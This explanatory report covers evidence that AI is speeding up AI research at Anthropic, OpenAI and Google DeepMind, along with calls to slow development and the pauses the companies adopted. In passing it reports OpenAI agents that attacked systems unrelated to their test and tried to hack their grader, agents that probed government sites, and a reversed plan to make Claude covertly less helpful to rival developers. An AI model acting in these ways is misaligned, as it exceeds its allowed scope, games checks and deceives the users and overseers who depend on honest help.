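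Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark cautioned that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs would get 52 times faster.

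Judgment is harder to test. To try, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the human researcher was about to take a wrong turn, a selection that favored Claude. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whose next step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice above the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

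The 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments where the person had done badly. In a check on 127 moments where the person had made a strong move, reported in a footnote, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers made strong and weak moves equally often, a model with those two scores would win about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is better evidence than either number alone, though it still depends on one Claude model judging another's work.

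Favaro and Clark concluded that people were still better at choosing problems and noticing dead ends. They considered the objection that these skills matter most, and replied that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. They thought the trend was unlikely to stall, and expected AI to do most of the development while people set directions and judged results. They considered full recursive self-improvement plausible but not inevitable.

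Anthropic gave conditional support to slowing down. It wrote that for a pause to be credible, laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

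### From more code to faster research

Anthropic had already found that as Claude wrote more code, people couldn't review it fast enough, which is one reason why more code doesn't bring equally more progress. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose a research project takes sixteen days, eight of them spent coding and eight on everything else, such as reading, thinking, waiting for results and arguing about them. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes one day and the project takes nine. That is 16 ÷ 9, or about 1.8 times faster. In general, if coding takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster,

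speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Coding's half share of the time is an assumption, because Anthropic didn't publish how its researchers divide their time. The overall speedup depends heavily on that share. An eightfold gain in coding makes the work as a whole 1.3 times faster if coding takes a quarter of the time, and 2.9 times faster if it takes three quarters.

This does not apply directly to Anthropic, which measured how much code people merged rather than how quickly they wrote it. In the sixteen-day example, a researcher finishes 1.8 projects in the time one used to take, and so writes 1.8 times as much code. To merge eight times as much, people must be writing far more code per project than before.

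Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure implies if the extra code is worth having. He borrowed a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which

research output = codeˢ × other work¹⁻ˢ

This allows code to replace some of the other work. A researcher might run ten small experiments instead of spending time working out which one was most promising. If s is one half, eight times as much code gives 8^½, or 2.83, times the output. Kwa said one half was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

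| Share of time spent coding | Coding 8 times faster, same code per project | Coding instant, same code per project | 8 times as much code, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2.8x |
| 75% | 2.9x | 4x | 4.8x |
| 90% | 4.7x | 10x | 6.5x |

Kwa also varied how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. With the share at one half, his answer stayed close to 2.8 across most of the plausible range. He was more worried about the quality of the code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as wordy as the old, which Kwa admits is a sketchy estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of his model that separates routine from important code gives a gain of about twofold.

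Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. He guessed that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

More productive researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing to the power 0.45. A 2.83-fold gain in labour then makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. (The near match with the sixteen-day example is a coincidence.) The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* considers AI progress as a whole. It attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of that progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending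 on data, and it estimates that faster engineering makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

An experiment would be better than a formula, but good experiments have become difficult to run. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks programmers could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and found the results unreliable, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those programmers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial would have understated the benefit. The alternative is to survey people, and when METR (2026) asked technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

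### What OpenAI's researchers used

OpenAI's September figures mostly measure how much its staff use AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek explained that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday, including time from agents that other agents launched. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours overnight adds three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents find anything, so the figure doesn't reliably measure output. It could also rise because agents had become slower, although OpenAI's other data make that explanation unlikely.

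The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The company calculated this at the prices it charges customers, so its own costs were presumably lower. It counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. A company would be unlikely to allow that much use if it thought the agents were useless, but the figures don't show how much faster the work goes.

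OpenAI came closer to measuring research when it counted experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired many more chips since 2025, and it didn't separate their effect from that of AI. It also sorted the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating results, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. Agents were doing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Fewer researchers were asking for help in an internal technical support channel, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

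The agents' success rates are the most direct evidence that they accomplish something. For tasks whose outcome OpenAI's AI classifier could determine, the rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-line correction or could save the task from failure, so it is hard to know how much of the work the agents did. OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress, as in Amdahl's law.

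OpenAI published the 3.1 figure in September so that the public could follow its progress towards something it didn't know how to do safely. It later reused the figure in a business essay, using its own experience as an example to argue that more capable models make more kinds of work worth paying for. The essay repeated that people still set the research priorities. The figure works well as promotion because OpenAI sells AI partly by usage, and agent hours are a measure of usage.

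### Google DeepMind's two answers

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

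Google claims that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. This is compatible with the 88%, because Google's figure measures how much of the code AI writes, while the 88% measures how often somebody has to get involved. An engineer who approves a plan, lets an agent write the program and corrects one mistake has contributed to the change without writing much of it. Neither figure measures how much time people saved.

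In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that the term here covers AI that helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it. His description counts as AI that assists researchers under the definitions used to sort companies' claims.

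His remark and the October finding can both be true. AI may only be offsetting a slowdown. If the ability index used to rise by ten points a year and people working alone would now raise it by six, AI could add the other four and the index would still rise at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking partly about the release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth, and a company can release variants of one generation quickly while its best model improves at the old rate. Three of the four came out after Argon, so the situation may have changed.

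The two explanations of Argon are harder to reconcile. In October, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's strong score to computing and investment. Six weeks later, in a newspaper interview, Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for a run of models that began with Argon. A model's success can have several major causes, but each explanation suited its setting. Under the company's safety framework, a finding that AI had substantially accelerated progress would have called for stronger security and a written safety case, while the same claim in an interview makes the laboratory look advanced.

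### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside attempt to measure the speed of progress at one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

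The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. The index estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, because new models take harder tests than old ones did and a simple average would not account for that. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, says Anthropic's version covers around 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9.

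| METR's calculation | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Same data, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, it covers only the error in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because the scores have no natural unit. The same model could have improved by 10 points or by 19, depending on how an analyst assumes the difficulty of the tests is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch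 before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

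Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made the work harder to verify. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capability and safety work, so the assessment can't show whether safety research has kept up. That matters if automated research is supposed to make AI safer. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

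Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim, about well-specified tasks that a program or a marker can score. The team also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

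### Whether it is the same twofold increase

METR's "about 2x" looks like the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra concluded from it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. METR itself had said only that a crossing was plausible with the July models.

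The two measures overlap but differ in baseline and scope. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, during part of which Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI was contributing much. That could be slower than METR's baseline, because it leaves out AI's early help, or faster, if Anthropic once sustained faster progress than it did in 2024. The policy also covers overall progress, including expected progress, while METR's figure covers only measured progress on tasks with clear answers.

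A doubling of Anthropic's speed since last year also doesn't mean that AI doubles its speed today. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be running at 1.2 times last year's speed without AI, compared with 2 times with it. The acceleration factor, which compares progress with and without AI's help, would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

Cotra also worked backwards from the bottleneck argument to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if it really has doubled overall progress. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024 imply that about 40% of progress came from physical computing and 60% from better methods. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so if labour and chips matter equally, labour has to become 2.7², or about seven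 times, as productive. Cotra's range was four to nine times, which she raised to perhaps ten because each new discovery takes more work than the last.

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Cotra found the match surprisingly good. But staff voted with emoji reactions on a workplace chat service, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In July, Kwa had estimated a speedup of only about 2.5 times. Anthropic's better models since then, and the fact that Kwa counted only AI's help with coding, could explain some of the difference. METR's estimate may also be too high, or chips may limit research less than Cotra assumed.

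Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two seemed plausible. Using figures in the confidential version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

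## Calls to slow down and what the companies did

On 28 July 2026, many employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the US government that asked for a way to slow AI development. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could learn to understand or control them. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

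### What the employees requested

The signatories wanted the government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A technical tool might be a way to check from outside what a data centre is training, and a governance tool might be a body that decides when everyone has to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* also explained that they wanted the option of slowing down later if it became necessary.

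Their argument was about competition. If two laboratories are each six months from finishing a model that both consider risky, and only one waits another six months to improve its safeguards, the other releases its model on time, wins the customers and exposes the world to much the same risk. If both wait, neither loses its position and everyone gains six months. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would most like to race while the other waits, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. But a laboratory that sincerely prefers to wait, as long as its rivals do too, needs only proof that they are waiting. The companies usually say they are willing to wait on those terms, but nobody can currently supply that proof.

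A copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The total later reached 1,386. Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half the names on the first day, although Google is a far larger company. The last row is so small that it could include few people, if any, from Elon Musk's AI company or any Chinese laboratory, which is a weakness in a plan that depends on everyone slowing down together.

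The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Five months earlier, Kaplan had defended weakening Anthropic's pledge to halt, but signing was consistent with that, because he had argued then that it made little sense to stop alone. The only chief executives among the twenty names at the top of the list are Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk are not among the twenty, though Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. It's harder to tell which ordinary employees didn't sign, since 267 people signed anonymously on the first day.

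The signatories wanted different things. In personal comments below the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Sutskever warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The signatories could agree more easily to develop the tools than on when to use them. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later but also called for mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested.

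### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The agents targeted systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

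He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

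Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Outside evaluation doesn't slow AI development by itself, but companies would have little reason to trust each other's promises to slow down if nobody could check them.

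*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

On 30 November, twelve days after Anthropic priced those shares, Amodei published the second essay. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose AI's benefits. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and regulate the speed of AI development.

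The more specific of these was a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei meant this to prevent full recursive self-improvement while still letting companies use AI for ordinary engineering. He compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

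The other was a limit on the frontier as a whole. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei considered two versions. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and use of more capable models until their safeguards improved. Amodei preferred the second because it would reward companies for making their models safer.

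The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks caps are more promising. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), supported giving the government power to block models, but predicted that judgments about their risks would be contested because the science of assessing those risks is still poor. Inspectors can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is aligned. But a cap would also slow a company that had found a safe way to proceed, so companies would have less incentive to look for one.

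Amodei wants Anthropic to show other companies that responsible practices are possible. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admitted that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that a company can also set an example from second place, which Amodei acknowledged in a footnote.

### What the companies slowed

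Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work.

| Act | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Known or estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt, August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Altman expected later releases to slip, but not the next one |
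| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Its misuse filters weren't good enough | New frontier models | Until the filters improve | Some launches moved back |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | One pretraining run | At least six weeks, from November to January | Dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, by one estimate |
| Anthropic's waiting period | No incident; a small first step towards the proposed law | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Two to four weeks, by the same group's estimate, if Anthropic keeps it up |

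Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the company rewards it for good results. A company can stop one stage and continue the other.

### OpenAI's halt and the chips it freed

OpenAI announced its halt on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety.

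The Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) wrote in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (roughly, "Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks") that OpenAI had resumed some of the training by the time of the announcement. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to see how the models behaved and to test its safeguards. Its new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watched.

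The monitoring may matter more than the two-week halt, because a company can make up the lost time but has to keep paying for monitoring for as long as it runs.

After a later restriction, OpenAI found that other work had absorbed about 85% of the computing power this freed. Whether this undermines a restriction depends on what the other work is. If safety researchers got the computing power, the restriction did what a slowdown is supposed to do. If capability researchers used it to look for better training methods, they may have recovered some of the lost time, because a more efficient method would reduce the computing power needed for the delayed training run. The finding is a good argument for the caps that Lifland prefers, since a limit on all research computing would also cover the other work.

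Some of the people Liu quoted doubted OpenAI's account. They asked what evidence outsiders would see that a model had become safe enough to continue. One suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a run was halted for safety or because it was going badly, although the Hugging Face incident, which was public and embarrassing, somewhat supports OpenAI's account. The halt also came at a bad time commercially. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, but investors were reportedly disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster.

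In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Both pauses followed alarming behaviour by its models, which makes them easier to believe than a precaution without a visible cause, but also means that OpenAI acted only after its existing safeguards had failed.

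### Why six weeks may buy only three days

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that advance the frontier.

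News coverage sometimes confused this delay with the separate pause on releases. Johnson, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Anthropic had not yet begun to train the model. Amodei said he might extend the delay if Anthropic's safety and security weren't satisfactory by January.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is small because it assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

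A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's own model, gives a similar number. If the next Claude would make research 6% faster than the current one does, researchers who go without it for 42 days would fall behind by about 6% of that time, or two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, they would fall behind by 14 days (42 − 42 ÷ 1.5). The time lost therefore depends heavily on how much better the next model is at AI research than the current one.

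The estimate also implicitly assumes that the danger comes from a later AI model. If the delayed model is the first dangerous one, it could arrive nearly six weeks late. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay, and their estimate of two to three days is the middle of a range.

Amodei is measuring how much Anthropic gives up in the six weeks, while the forecasters are measuring how much time the world gains. If OpenAI and Google keep training, the sacrifice is real, because customers may switch to a better model, but the world gains very little time. Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of safety. If the six weeks let Anthropic protect its model weights from thieves, they could improve safety a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original schedule.

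*AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay came out. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to be expensive.

### Fourteen days, or sixty

The waiting period is shorter than the pretraining delay, but the AI Futures Project expects it to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it permanently, because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland gave estimates for two milestones: first, AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research, and then AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

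| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. But a company could argue that a slightly better version doesn't advance the frontier and so doesn't have to wait.

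The delays grow at later milestones because the waits accumulate, but each delay is shorter than the sum of the waits before it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock found a delay of only 37 days, because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

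Häggström was scathing about the offer anyway. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he needed to stop. After reading the second essay, he revised the figure from 50 to 85. Gould and Bostock also argued that the proposal fell short of its purpose. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two, but even the 60-day version he wants in law would provide about four months.

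That is a fair criticism of the waiting period as a way to buy time, but the period may have another use. Anthropic promised to keep each new model out of research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which leaves its safety researchers free to use the model from the first day. For two weeks they would have a better model than their colleagues in capabilities research. That should slightly raise the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, if Anthropic can tell the two kinds of research apart. The company will also get practice in enforcing such a rule on its own staff and learn whether it can, which Lifland counted in favour of the waiting period.

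Lifland wanted much more than this. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China or a wait of 14 or 90 days. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he said little about other countries in the second essay.

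### The limits Anthropic put on other developers

In June 2026, the month it published its essay on AI building itself, Anthropic decided to make Claude covertly less helpful to people outside the company who were using it to develop frontier models. It gave safety as its reason. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping the capability for itself. Anthropic then reversed the decision.

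There is a reasonable safety argument for such a limit. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, giving it to every laboratory that pays for a subscription makes the danger harder to contain, and Anthropic can't check what safeguards those customers use. But Howard's objection exposes a weakness in this argument, because Anthropic's own researchers would still have had the full abilities of Claude. The limit would have slowed Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic, widening its lead. In 2023, the company had told private investors that the best laboratories could expect their lead to widen.

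Keeping the limits secret made them more harmful. A developer who is openly refused can switch to another model, but one who unknowingly gets worse help may conclude that a good idea has failed or that Claude is less capable than it is. Secret limits could also mislead outside researchers trying to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, a question Anthropic was then asking the public to take seriously.

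Unlike this policy, the 14-day wait restricts Anthropic's own researchers, and the company announced it openly. It is also much milder, since it ends after two weeks.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

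American antitrust law treats an agreement among rivals to hold back their products much like an agreement to raise prices, because both harm customers. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that evidence that competitors behaved alike isn't enough, and executives who give similar speeches may simply share an opinion. But a company that says it will slow down if its rivals do comes close to inviting them to make a deal. The companies can't easily drop that condition, because they would lose too much business by slowing down alone.

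Their other actions carry less legal risk. Courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, which covers a request like the employees' statement. A company may also delay its own model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did. The joint limits in Amodei's plan are riskier, and he wrote in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

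The companies disagreed about how much antitrust law should hold them back. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, since laboratories can improve their monitoring or let in evaluators without agreeing on anything with each other. An agreement on how fast to train models is harder to defend without a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help the companies' lawyers but wouldn't stop customers from suing.

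## Outside studies and critics: warning, advertisement or both

Anthropic gave something up when it delayed its next model and kept new models out of capabilities research for two weeks. It may have done so because it believes its warnings about self-improving AI, or because it thought a reputation for caution was worth it. Outsiders have studied how many AI researchers share these worries and argued about whether the companies mean what they say.

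### What researchers said anonymously

The most direct evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through conference workshops. The other ten were professional contacts or were suggested by earlier participants as likely to have thought about the subject or to disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and five worked at other businesses or nonprofits.

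The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. Participants said how they expected AI to speed up AI research, whether this speedup could reinforce itself, and whether companies would sell the systems that did it or keep them in-house. They also compared the danger with other AI risks and discussed "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

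Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify the other risks because faster progress would bring every dangerous ability sooner. In 17, they feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

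Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to have truly new ideas or to tell good ideas from bad ones. Everyone from a frontier company reported regular discussions of the subject at work, whereas one doctoral student said an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group also had reason to doubt the other's judgment, because universities reward scepticism, while companies attract believers and need investors to have high expectations.

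Because the participants were anonymous, the interviews offer some evidence about whether the companies' warnings are sincere. If executives had invented the danger to sell AI, their researchers would have little reason to repeat it to someone who wouldn't publish their names. One company researcher said leaders brought up these worries on their own and encouraged staff to think about them. That counts against a purely cynical explanation, although employees can sincerely believe a claim that is also good for business.

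A search for papers on an "intelligence explosion" finds people already interested in the subject, and the 157 who didn't take part may care less, so the 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers are worried. Field developed the coding categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. Some counts also vary within the paper. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but in the results section the figure is half of the 20 who clearly addressed a similar question. Krueger later signed a statement against Anthropic, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

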